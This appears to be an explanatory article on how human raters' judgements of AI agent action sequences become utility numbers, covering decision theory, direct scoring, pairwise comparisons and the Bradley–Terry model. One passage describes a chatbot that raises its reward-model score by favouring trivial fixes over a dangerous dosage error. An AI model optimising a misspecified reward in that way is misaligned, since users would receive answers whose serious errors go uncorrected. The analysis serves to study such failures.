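# How people assign utility numbers to AI action sequences, and how reliable those numbers are

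## What a utility number for a sequence of actions means

Many AI systems now work as agents. Someone gives them a goal, and they click, type, run commands or send messages, step by step, until they finish or give up. Developers need to know which behaviour is good, but much of it can't be judged by a test or formula, so they ask raters, who may be paid crowdworkers, specialists, ordinary users or supervisors. A rater looks at what an agent did or proposes to do and gives a judgement, which is turned into a number. Developers use these numbers to compare and train agents. The procedure for getting the judgement, including the question, the display and the form of the answer, is called elicitation. Its aim is to obtain a utility, a number for how good something is, built so that a higher expected number means a better choice. Much of the vocabulary comes from economists and decision theorists,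 who worked on utilities long before AI agents existed.

Suppose an agent has to book a trip to a meeting in Lisbon. Over twenty steps, it searches for flights, compares fares, buys a ticket, finds a hotel, fills in forms and pays. A rater reads the record and gives the run a 7. She may mean only that she likes it better than the runs she gave a 6, or she may mean that it is as far above a 5 as a 5 is above a 3. She may be rating the trip itself, which is fine, or how the agent booked it, which was reckless, since at step 6 it bought a non-refundable ticket without checking the dates of the meeting and was lucky that they matched. A developer who sees only the number can't tell which she meant.

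### Rewards, returns and values

The rater reads an action sequence, or trajectory, which lists in order the actions the agent took (or plans to take) and the states it passed through. It is written τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), where s₀ is the starting situation and a₀ the first action. In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for automatic judges of agents that operate computers, a trajectory is a task instruction followed by steps that each pair a screenshot with the agent's thought and action. A sequence of twenty steps is rather short. The 1,794 coding-agent runs in *Failure as a Process* (2026) contain more than 63,000 steps, about 35 per run, and *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 61 steps for an agent repairing real software.

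The outcome is whatever a person is ultimately judging. It can be the final state alone, such as a correct booking. If the person also cares how the agent got there, the outcome has to be the whole sequence.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scored behaviour, has names for the numbers along the way. A reward r(s, a) is the number for taking action a in state s. It may well be zero at most steps and arrive only at the end, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. The return is the sum of the rewards over the sequence:

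R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less; with γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. Value and advantage look ahead:

V(s) = the return to expect from state s onward, if the agent behaves as it usually does

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual. The advantage A is how much better that is than behaving as usual from s onward.

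In the Lisbon example, suppose the right trip is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, with no reward before the end and no discount. Suppose also that just before step 6, an agent following its usual policy has an 80% chance of getting the booking right, so the value there is 8. Buying the ticket without checking the dates lowers the chance to 50%, so the value falls to 5 and the purchase has an advantage of −3. The dates then turn out to match, and the return is 10. A rater could defend 8, 5, −3 or 10, depending on how she interpreted the question.

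Nobody knows the true values in ordinary rating work, but they can be measured with many extra runs. Shen and colleagues restarted a coding agent from intermediate points of its own failed runs and counted how often it then succeeded, which took 331 restarts per run on average. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the success rate from a given point estimates the value at that point.

### Order and size

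*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their information. On an ordinal scale, such as the paper's example of mineral hardness, any change that keeps the order does so. On an interval scale, the relative sizes of the differences matter too, so the only changes allowed have the form x′ = ax + b with a positive a, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. "Twice as much" has no meaning on an interval scale because these changes can alter ratios: 20 is twice 10, but 20 °C and 10 °C are 68 °F and 50 °F. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so only the unit can change and "twice as much" is meaningful.

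Decision theorists call utility ordinal if only the order of the numbers is meaningful, and cardinal if the differences between them are meaningful too. It matters which kind a rater's scores are, because people who collect ratings nearly always average them. Stevens warned that the mean of ordinal scores is wrong to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal. He did not want to ban such averages and conceded that they are often useful, but he urged caution about conclusions drawn from them.

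An agent's plans rarely have certain results, so comparing them requires averaging the utilities of their possible outcomes. For example, plan A for the Lisbon trip might be certain to lead to a trip the rater scores 6, while plan B is equally likely to lead to a trip she scores 10 or one she scores 1. Plan B averages 5.5, so plan A wins. If she scored the best trip 20 instead of 10, the three trips would stay in the same order, so nothing would have changed if the scores were only ordinal. But plan B would now average 10.5 and beat plan A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has a similar case, in which raising a single utility from 5 to 10 reverses the comparison of two prospects.

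To find out whether the best trip is a 10 or a 20, we can ask the rater to choose between the middling trip for certain and a gamble that yields the best trip with probability p and the worst one otherwise. We then vary p until she has no preference. Health economists and decision theorists call this a standard gamble. If the best trip is a 10, she has no preference when 10p + 1(1 − p) = 6, so p is 5/9, about 56%. If it is a 20, p is 5/19, about 26%. Plan B offers a 50% chance of the best trip, so she would choose the middling trip if the best trip is a 10 and Plan B if it is a 20, even though both labellings rank the trips in the same order.

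### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

This only works if a person's answers about gambles are consistent with each other. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what that consistency requires. They considered preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any list of outcomes with their probabilities. An agent's plan is a lottery in this sense. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes four axioms.

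- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she finds A at least as good as B, she also finds a gamble between A and some third thing at least as good as the same gamble with B in place of A, whatever the third thing is.

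Her preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a function u that gives each outcome a number such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability: EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

Her preferences determine u only up to a positive scale factor and a constant, so any u′ = a·u + b with a positive a represents them equally well. If we double every number in the first version of the Lisbon example and add 3, plan A scores 15 and plan B scores 14, so A still wins. Utility is therefore measured on an interval scale. A 7 has no meaning until we know what two other outcomes score, and one rater's 7 need not match another's, since each can choose her own zero and unit.

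Critics of the theorem mostly attack its axioms. The economist Maurice Allais gave a famous example in which people's choices violate independence. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people would rather have a 33% chance of $2,500 than a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function fits both choices, yet people who make them do not seem foolish. Critics also dispute completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers deny that rationality requires a person to have a view on every pair of options. A rater could easily have no settled view on whether an agent that leaked a customer's address did worse than one that missed a deadline.

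Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe the theorem as what permits designers to build numerical models of human preference, then list ways real ratings can fail to meet its conditions. The visual layout of the options affects what people choose, preferences can shift as someone labels successive examples, and measured preferences may not be transitive. The theorem can still be useful, but it is safer to treat it as a standard that a set of ratings may or may not meet than as a description of something already in the rater's mind.

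### From whole sequences to single steps

The outcomes in the theorem can be anything, including whole action sequences. In the version given in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a function from trajectories to numbers can represent someone's preferences between lotteries over finitely many trajectories if and only if those preferences satisfy the four axioms.

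It would be convenient if one could then break the utility of a run into rewards for its steps. In one sense this is trivial. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, define the reward for a step t after a history h as the change in utility that the step brings about:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history with the step added. The rewards over a run sum to the utility of the whole run minus that of the empty history, because the intermediate terms cancel. However, each reward depends on everything that happened before the step. The Lisbon agent's first email to confirm with the hotel is useful, but sending the same email again is a nuisance, so no fixed reward for "send confirmation email" fits both cases.

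Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom to get a reward that depends only on the latest step. When the same step is placed before two different histories, the utility gap between them must shrink or stay the same, and the factor by which it changes must depend only on that step. The double email breaks this rule because sending the email is better than doing nothing, but once it has been sent, doing nothing is better than sending it again. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) reach a related result in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. Preferences that don't depend on the past yield a reward for each step and a multiplier on the return still to come, but a plain sum of rewards requires a stronger condition. A person can therefore have coherent utilities for whole runs even when no set of per-step rewards adds up to them.

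### What raters judge, and who else supplies numbers

Benchmark questions are often about finished runs. For *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a collection of 1,302 runs by web agents, annotators saw the goal, then the agent's reasoning, action and a screenshot for each step, and answered questions about success, side effects and repetitiveness. A finished run has no uncertain steps left, so an overall score for it comes closest to the utility of an outcome.

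A rater who has to approve a plan before the agent carries it out doesn't know which outcome will follow. Her number should therefore be an expected utility, so she has to estimate the probabilities of the possible outcomes as well as their utilities. If she gives the plan a 4, she may dislike the intended outcome, or she may like it very much but doubt that the agent will achieve it.

The merit of a single step is yet another quantity, and its closest formal counterpart is the advantage. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) presents a learning algorithm, COACH, based on the idea that people's praise and blame for an agent's actions behave like advantages. If so, a good action should earn less praise once the agent does it routinely. But raters may not be able to see advantages in a long record. Shen and colleagues had a software engineer read failed coding runs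 and mark the first mistake in each. They could check ten of the marked steps against their restarts, and at five of them the agent's chance of success had not fallen. This is a small sample from one engineer, but four AI judges did no better, as 64 of the 95 steps they marked showed no drop.

Utility numbers can also come from a fixed rule or another AI system. A designer can write a rule in advance, such as 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it does not, and then nobody looks at the individual run. For *ComputerSD* (2026), a model named Kimi K3 labelled 34,188 steps of computer-use runs and marked 59.9% of them incorrect. People and models can also label runs together. In *Failure as a Process*, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two human annotators reviewed each run and made the final decision on every label. A finding about how consistently people score runs does not carry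 over to models that score runs in their place, or vice versa.

The best-known way to turn human judgements into a training signal is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect human judgements, usually choices between two answers to the same request, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns frequencies of choice into numbers, links the choices to scores. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them without a person needing to see them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement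 learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

Lambert and colleagues describe a standard version for text in which a complete answer receives a single score, with no discounting (γ = 1), so the whole sequence counts as one action. They also note that developers often reduce ratings to one chosen and one rejected answer. A pair that a rater scored 9 and 2 then leaves the same record as a pair she scored 6 and 5. But the reinforcement learning step maximises the average of the reward model's scores, and an average depends on the sizes of the scores, which this record leaves out.

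## Direct scores: asking people to rate behaviour on a scale

The simplest way to get a utility number is direct rating, in which a person scores one piece of behaviour on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10. To use these scores in training, a developer shows the rater single actions, clips of a few seconds or whole runs, one at a time. The developer then fits a reward model that predicts her scores from the recorded states and actions. The model can score behaviour she hasn't rated, so a developer might use her scores for three hundred trip bookings to score a hundred thousand more.

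### Live scores for single actions

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2008, collects scores while the agent acts. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal used it to teach a wheeled robot called Nexi. Every couple of seconds, Nexi turned left or right, moved forward or stayed still, depending on where a certain object was. The rater held a remote control with one button for approval (+1) and another for disapproval (−1).

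People need a moment to react, so a press usually refers to something the robot did slightly earlier. The algorithm divides each press among the actions under way 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before it. If Nexi stopped turning and started to move forward half a second before a +1, each action gets about +0.5. To predict an action's score in a new position, the algorithm averages the action's scores in the most similar earlier positions, and shrinks the average towards zero if those positions weren't very similar.

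Nexi then takes the action with the highest predicted score. It ignores later rewards, which amounts to setting the discount γ to 0. Knox and colleagues justify this by assuming that the rater has already considered an action's long-term effects when she presses the button. If so, a press is closer to Q(s, a), the expected return after the action, than to a reward for one step. But she has to teach the right action for every kind of situation, because she can't just reward the robot for arriving.

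Knox taught the robot Nexi five behaviours, including approaching the object and turning away from it, by changing only his feedback. The first took 27 minutes of active training. Nearly all the failed sessions failed because what the rater saw didn't match the robot's record of where the object was or which action it was taking. Sometimes the cameras lost the object and Nexi went on acting on its last known position. Sometimes Nexi had begun a new action but wasn't yet visibly moving, so the score went to the wrong action. Adding an alarm and making the actions longer helped.

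Knox was the only rater in that study, but *Deep TAMER* (2017) reports a test in which nine people each spent 15 minutes teaching an agent to play the video game Bowling. All nine agents matched or beat the average scores of the people who taught them. So in a simple game, people can usefully rate play that is better than their own.

### Clips, whole runs and written answers

Raters who score an agent live have to keep up with its speed. Most later methods show them recordings instead, and the developer has to decide how long the recordings should be. A two-second clip makes it clear which actions the score is for, but may leave out their consequences. A score for a whole run covers the consequences but doesn't show which steps deserve the credit. Developers usually train the reward model to divide the credit by giving each step a reward and fitting the sum to the score, although, as the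 previous section explained, some coherent preferences over whole runs don't fit any such sum.

People can rate a language model's answers in the same way, with a request and its answer in place of a clip. The rater may give the answer a number of stars, or score attributes such as correctness and politeness separately. Attribute scores tell the developer more about what the rater liked, but to train on a single reward someone has to combine them, and the weights that person chooses can change which answer scores higher. Suppose answer A scores 9 for correctness and 3 for politeness, and answer B scores 5 and 8. With equal weights, A averages 6 and B averages 6.5. If correctness counts double, A averages 7 and B averages 6.

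For language models, choices between two answers (covered in the next section) are far more common than scores. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) remark in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that people often use "RLHF" as if it meant learning from such choices. Much of the research on how to learn from direct scores uses robots and simulated bodies.

### Turning scores into a training signal

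A developer can train a model to predict scores by reducing the squared gap between each prediction and the actual score. For a run scored 7, a prediction of 6 gives a squared error of 1, and a prediction of 4 gives a squared error of 9. This method, called squared-error regression, treats the scores as quantities, so the step from 3 to 4 counts as much as the step from 8 to 9.

Developers can also transform the scores before training on them. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) takes the logarithm of each rating to keep training stable. This makes the step from 1 to 2 larger than the step from 4 to 5, regardless of how the rater judged those steps. The paper's combination of regression and classification beat classification alone in six simulated tasks, but a program produced all the ratings, so the experiments don't show whether the logarithm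 suits human ratings.

Many scales have words on them instead of numbers, and it isn't obvious how far "good" lies above "ok". White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat ratings as classes. Their reward model predicts a return for each clip, rescaled so that the lowest in the data is 0 and the highest is 1. Boundaries divide this range into bands, one for each class. If the rater called 30% of the clips "very bad", the algorithm puts the first boundary where 30% of the predicted returns fall below it. The bands can have different widths, and a strict rater gets different boundaries from a lenient one. The probability that she puts a clip with return R into class i is proportional to

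exp[−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)]

Here Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are the edges of the band, and a larger k means a less noisy rater. With five equal bands and k = 30, a clip with a return of 0.5 has a 62% chance of landing in the middle class, 19% for each class next to it and 0.5% for each class at the ends. Training adjusts the rewards to make the ratings people gave as probable as possible.

The formula above takes account of the order of the classes, which Wu and colleagues say this kind of training ignores. They object that mistaking a 3 for a 4 is penalised as much as mistaking it for a 1, as can happen in ordinary classification. The penalty here is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice. In the example, it is 1.7 if she chose a class next to the middle one and 5.3 if she chose one at the end.

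Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, have a better objection. The formula pulls all the clips in a class towards the same return, even if some of the "ok" clips are clearly better than others. Their own method uses only the order of the classes. It draws one run from each class, ranks the runs by predicted return and compares the ranks with the classes. In their example, three runs have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is the average squared difference:

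[(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 = 2/3

Ranks jump from one whole number to the next, which makes them hard to train on, so in practice the algorithm uses a smooth approximation.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that if the ratings contain no errors, the reward functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that place every run above all the runs in lower classes. If the ratings contain random errors, the loss fits the average rating a run would get. The order is then still correct as long as better runs get higher ratings on average, even if single ratings are often wrong. In their test, eight people rated clips of a robot arm and a one-legged hopping robot. Agents learned better with this loss than with White and colleagues' classification. On the hopping task, the average return was 1,410 with this loss and 724 with the classification.

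However, a loss that uses only order can't determine how large the differences are. The ranking loss is the same whether the best Lisbon trip is worth 10 or 20, but the choice between plans A and B in the previous section depended on that number.

### How many classes?

In one test by White and colleagues, one of the researchers rated clips of a simulated running cheetah on scales with two to eight classes. Agents learned better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that two classes leave out useful detail, while eight make it hard to give each class a clear meaning and apply it consistently.

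This result comes from one rater, with three training runs for each number of classes. In the paper's simulated ratings, which rule out rater confusion, more classes helped a simulated walker learn but hurt a four-legged robot. Kharyal and colleagues found, also with simulated ratings, that classification got worse as the number of classes changed, while their ranking loss stayed stable. At least part of the harm from having too many classes must therefore come from the training method. When Kharyal and colleagues let people choose how many classes to use, people chose between 4 and 12, with an average of a little over six.

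### Scores turned into pairs

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, found a way to use some of the information in the size of a score without taking it at face value. They ask for a score from 0 to 10 for each whole run, then compare it with the scores of earlier runs. Three hundred scored runs make 44,850 pairs. For each pair, the reward model learns a target probability that the run with the higher score really is better. If d is the gap between the two scores, the target is

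1 − 1/[2(d + 2)²]

A gap of five points gives a target of 99%, and a gap of half a point gives 92%. The paper describes the targets for similar scores as approaching 50%, but with the setting used in its experiments they never fall below 87.5%. In simulations with added scoring errors, these softened targets mostly led to better learning than treating every higher score as certainly better. Still, 92% is high for a gap of half a point, since people's scores often change by more than that when they rate the same behaviour again.

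### The same hundred clips, twice

*From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) measured how much people's scores change when they see the same behaviour again. Ninety crowdworkers judged three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a green button, each showing one movement. Half the workers clicked "good" or "bad", and the other half chose a number from 0 to 10. Everyone saw 200 clips, and the second hundred repeated the first in the same order. Nobody told the workers about the repetition, and three robotics researchers who tried the task beforehand didn't notice it. Scoring took no longer than clicking "good" or "bad", at about half an hour for either group.

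| Answer format | Same answer both times |
|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% |
| 0–10, exact match | 25.2% |
| 0–10, within one point | 58.2% |
| 0–10, within two points | 77.7% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are about as consistent as good-or-bad judgements if small mismatches count as agreement. But this makes chance agreement more likely. Someone who picked numbers from 0 to 10 at random would match her earlier answer 9% of the time and come within two points of it 40% of the time. Most people don't use the whole scale, and if she picked at random from only 4 to 8, she would come within two points 76% of the time, which is nearly the figure in the table. If she clicked one of two buttons at random, she would repeat her earlier answer 50% of the time, or more often if she favoured one button. Without knowing how often each worker gave each answer, we can't tell from these percentages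 which format is more consistent.

The workers' standards also drifted. After a correction for multiple tests, 27 of the 45 people who gave scores had a significantly different pattern of answers in the second session, compared with 15 of the 45 who chose between good and bad. More than half the workers in each group became more generous. A finer scale makes small shifts easier to detect, which may explain some of the gap between the groups. Still, a third of the workers who chose between good and bad changed significantly, on an easy task and within about half an hour.

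Workers also differed from each other. In the scoring group, a worker's answers differed significantly from those of 84% of the others, compared with 58% in the good-or-bad group. Some workers gave high scores to nearly everything.

That causes trouble for an algorithm such as TAMER, which needs negative numbers for bad behaviour. Suppose a generous rater gives bad movements a 6 and good ones a 9. If the developer subtracts 5, the midpoint of the scale, the robot gets +1 for bad movements and +4 for good ones, so it never hears that it did anything wrong. Yu and colleagues' correction, STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics), looks for two clusters in each rater's scores, one for behaviour she likes and one for behaviour she dislikes, wherever they lie on the scale. It works as follows:

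1. Split the first 20 scores at their average into a high group and a low group.
2. Put each later score into whichever group leaves the two groups further apart.
3. If a score could plausibly belong to either group, swap extreme cases between them to reduce the overlap.
4. Replace the score with a plus or a minus sign and a weight. The weight is larger if the score lies on the far side of its group's centre from the other group, and smaller if it lies between them.

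The generous rater's 6 now becomes negative.

To test the correction, Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER model on each worker's answers and ran each model ten times on the real robot, where the return could range from −50 to 14. Models trained on corrected scores had an average return 4.22 higher than models trained on good-or-bad answers, and 5.12 higher than models trained on the raw scores minus 5. Two simpler corrections, one of which counted everything above 5 as good, did no better than the good-or-bad answers. The extra detail in a score from 0 to 10 therefore improved returns on this task, but only after the algorithm had estimated how each person used the scale.

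Later work has mostly tried to make training tolerate inconsistent scores. Kharyal and colleagues found that people often gave different ratings to runs that the task's built-in reward function scored about the same. Some of these differences may be mistakes, and others may reflect things the raters cared about that the reward function left out. On the robot-arm task, agents trained on these human ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones. This is encouraging, but the result comes from seven people and one simple task. The section on consistency covers studies in which people rated the same chatbot answers more than once.

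### Unequal steps and missing room at the bottom

A rater can be perfectly consistent and still give scores that mislead a developer, because equal steps on the scale need not be equal steps in her judgement. Yu and colleagues point out that the distance from 5 to 7 may feel different from the distance from 3 to 5. For example, she might give a 3 to an agent that books nothing, a 5 to one that books the wrong week and a 7 to one that books the right week at a bad hotel. The second improvement may matter to her ten times as much as the first, but each adds two points. STEADY doesn't solve this, because it works only from her scores, which don't record how much each improvement matters to her.

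The other problem is that the scale has a lowest score. Suppose a rater gives a flawless Lisbon booking 10 and one with the wrong hotel 9. Another agent sends the company's customer records to a stranger, which she considers a thousand times worse than the wrong hotel. That run should score −990, but the lowest score she can give is 0, so her scores make the leak look only ten times worse.

Now imagine that a developer uses these scores to choose between two plans. One is certain to end in the wrong hotel. The other ends in a flawless booking unless it causes a leak. By the rater's own values, the second plan is better only if the chance of a leak is below 0.1%. By the recorded scores, it is better as long as the chance is below 10%, so the developer would accept a hundred times as much risk as she would. (The section on trade-off questions includes a similar calculation for driving.)

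The rater could try to avoid this by saving the 0 for the leak and scoring everything else in proportion. But then the wrong hotel would get 9.99, which rounds to 10, the same score as the flawless booking. With only ten points, she can tell ordinary runs apart or show how bad the worst ones are, but not both.

Kharyal and colleagues let their raters extend the scale. A rater who had already given one clip the lowest score could give a later, worse clip a −1. This puts the leak below every other run, but the ranking loss uses only the order, so a −1 and a −990 have the same effect. Squared-error regression would use the size of the number, but a few disasters could dominate training. Predicting −891 for a run scored −990 is only 10% off, but it adds as much to the loss as being one point off on each of 9,801 ordinary runs.

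### Labels and reference clips

A common way to reduce some of these problems is to describe what the points on the scale stand for. White and colleagues suggest labels such as "very bad", "bad", "ok", "good" and "very good", but people can disagree about what counts as "ok". Descriptions of behaviour leave less room for disagreement. Kharyal and colleagues told people who rated the hopping robot that the worst clips were the ones where it fell over at once. In better clips it briefly tried to stand, then made a single hop, and in the best it hopped several times in a row.

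Such descriptions also put the designer's opinions into the scores. The people who rated the robot arm had read that slow, controlled movements were better than fast, unstable ones. If they gave a fast arm a low score, they may only have been following the instructions. This is fine if the designer knows what good behaviour looks like, but then there is less reason to ask raters.

Reference clips counter drift more directly. In Liu and colleagues' interface, the rater sees each new run next to four she has already scored, along with their scores. Two are the runs with predicted returns closest to the new run's, and two are those with the most similar movements. She can correct old scores and skip runs that are too hard to judge. With this display, a few people trained a simulated robot arm to press a button using about three hundred scores each. The experiments compared training algorithms,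 not displays, so they didn't measure how much the reference clips contributed. Choosing references by predicted return could also bias the scores. If the reward model wrongly predicts that a new run is poor, the rater will see it next to poor runs and may score it lower than she would have without them.

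## Choices between two behaviours, turned into numbers

A rater who only picks the better of two trip bookings doesn't use a scale, so she can't become stricter or more lenient in how she applies one, or find that she has already given the lowest score when a worse booking comes along. But a single comparison doesn't produce the numbers developers need for training, so they derive them from how often people choose one behaviour over another.

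### From scores to choices

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) did much to bring about this change. People watched two clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. They could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. With 700 answers per task, agents on eight simulated robot tasks did nearly as well as agents that learned from the tasks' built-in rewards. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from another 900 answers, given in less than an hour, although nobody had written a reward function for backflips.

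Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently, especially clips of robot movements. This was their impression, and they give no figures for it. They did test whether comparisons are easier to learn from, using a program that knew the true rewards in place of a human rater. The program either reported each clip's total reward or picked the better clip. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari games, where the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than a plus or minus sign, neither method was consistently better. The program never misjudged a clip, so the test doesn't measure whether people are better at comparing than at scoring.

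Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone who trains language models on human preferences now uses comparisons and keeps any ratings as supplementary data.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns these choices into numbers. As Lambert explains in his book, it starts by giving each item a positive strength p. The probability that a rater chooses A over B is A's share of their combined strength:

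P(A over B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, she chooses A 75% of the time. Only the ratio of the strengths matters here. To get utilities, where differences matter, we write each strength as an exponential, p = e^u, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(u_A):

P(A over B) = e^(u_A) / (e^(u_A) + e^(u_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

The last expression is the logistic function of the utility gap, σ(u_A − u_B). Solving for the gap gives

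u_A − u_B = ln[P / (1 − P)]

so the gap is the logarithm of the odds that she chooses A.

| How often people choose A | Odds | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | ln 3 ≈ 1.1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | ln 9 ≈ 2.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | ln 99 ≈ 4.6 |

A reward model predicts u from the content of a behaviour or an answer. If the rater chose W and rejected L, the loss is, as with rating classes, minus the logarithm of the probability given to her choice:

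loss = −ln σ(u_W − u_L)

If the reward model scores W one point above L, it gives her choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores W one point below L, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to make the total loss as small as possible. Suppose people compare the same two bookings 100 times and choose A 75 times. With d for the gap, the total loss is

−75 ln σ(d) − 25 ln σ(−d)

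Its slope is 25σ(d) − 75[1 − σ(d)], which is zero when σ(d) = 0.75. Training therefore converges to d ≈ 1.1, the gap in the table.

For clips of behaviour, Christiano and colleagues defined u as the sum of the predicted rewards in the clip. They counted a tie as half a choice for each clip and left out pairs that the rater couldn't compare. The section on what people score when actions come in sequence covers whether people judge clips by adding up rewards.

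People's choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. If they choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the two utility gaps add up to 2.2, so the model predicts that they will choose A over C 90% of the time. If they do so 99% of the time, no set of utilities fits all three rates. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a series of proofs that the usual fitting method recovers the true numbers, but these proofs assume that the choices follow the model.

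Even when the model fits, the zero point is arbitrary, as on any interval scale. When people compare language models' answers, the answers are nearly always to the same request, so each request can have its own zero. A poem that scores 5 is therefore not necessarily better than a piece of medical advice that scores 3. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against interpreting a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that choices between answers to the same request can't settle trade-offs across requests (see the section on trade-off questions).

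### Where the size of the gap comes from

The size of a utility gap depends entirely on how often people disagree with each other or waver, even though the gaps look cardinal (4.6 is about four times 1.1). One way to justify the formula is to suppose that a rater's impression of each answer varies around its true utility, and that she picks whichever looks better at that moment. If the utilities are far apart compared with this variation, she nearly always makes the same choice. On this view, utility is measured in units of the rater's variation, so a more careful rater with the same values would produce larger gaps. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general model of uncertain quality, but only under specific assumptions about how the quality is distributed.

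Suppose a chatbot's answer contains a typo, and 99% of raters prefer a version with the typo corrected. Another answer recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, and 99% of raters prefer a version with the right dose. Both corrections get a gap of 4.6. Almost anyone would say the dose matters far more, but the raters were asked only which version they preferred, not how much it mattered. If the dose is hard to check and only 90% of raters notice the error, its gap falls to 2.2. A chatbot that learns to raise its average score would then gain twice as much from correcting the typo as from correcting the dose.

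The opposite can happen too. If half the raters strongly want an agent to ask before it spends money and the other half strongly want it not to bother them, the gap is zero. (The section on putting several people's scores on one scale discusses such mixed groups.)

Large gaps are also hard to measure. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) shows that choices carry very little information about strong preferences. The information in one comparison is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the choice rate, so it takes about 19 times as many comparisons to measure a gap at a 99% choice rate as precisely as one at 75%. Careless answers make this worse. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the right choice is. The choice rate then can't exceed 95%, and a rate of 94% implies a gap of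 4.5, compared with 2.8 under the plain formula. So when people nearly always agree, the estimated gap depends heavily on the error rate the developer assumes.

### One comparison per pair

Developers rarely have choice rates for individual pairs. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) notes that large-scale RLHF typically includes each comparison only once. A single choice gives a choice rate of 100%, for which the formula gives an infinite gap, so the reward model can only arrive at a sensible gap by generalising from other pairs.

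If a dataset has thousands of pairs in which one answer has a typo, and raters choose the clean answer 99% of the time, the reward model can learn a gap of 4.6 for typos in general. Dose errors are much rarer, so their gap may depend on which other pairs the reward model treats as similar. If those pairs contain factual errors that raters often miss, the gap will be small. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected answer in a dataset is obviously bad, a reward model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusals but nothing about subtle untruths. I expect agent runs to be even harder to learn from, because two runs of 35 steps differ in many ways and the rater makes only one choice between them.

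### Asking how much better

The obvious remedy is to ask raters how strong their preference is. Lambert describes a five-point scale, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and the eight-point scale without a tie that Anthropic used for early versions of its chatbot Claude.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) made the first comparison of scores and choices on matching data. Three to five annotators read each request with two answers and scored both answers on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. Then they chose the better answer and labelled the strength of their preference as slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

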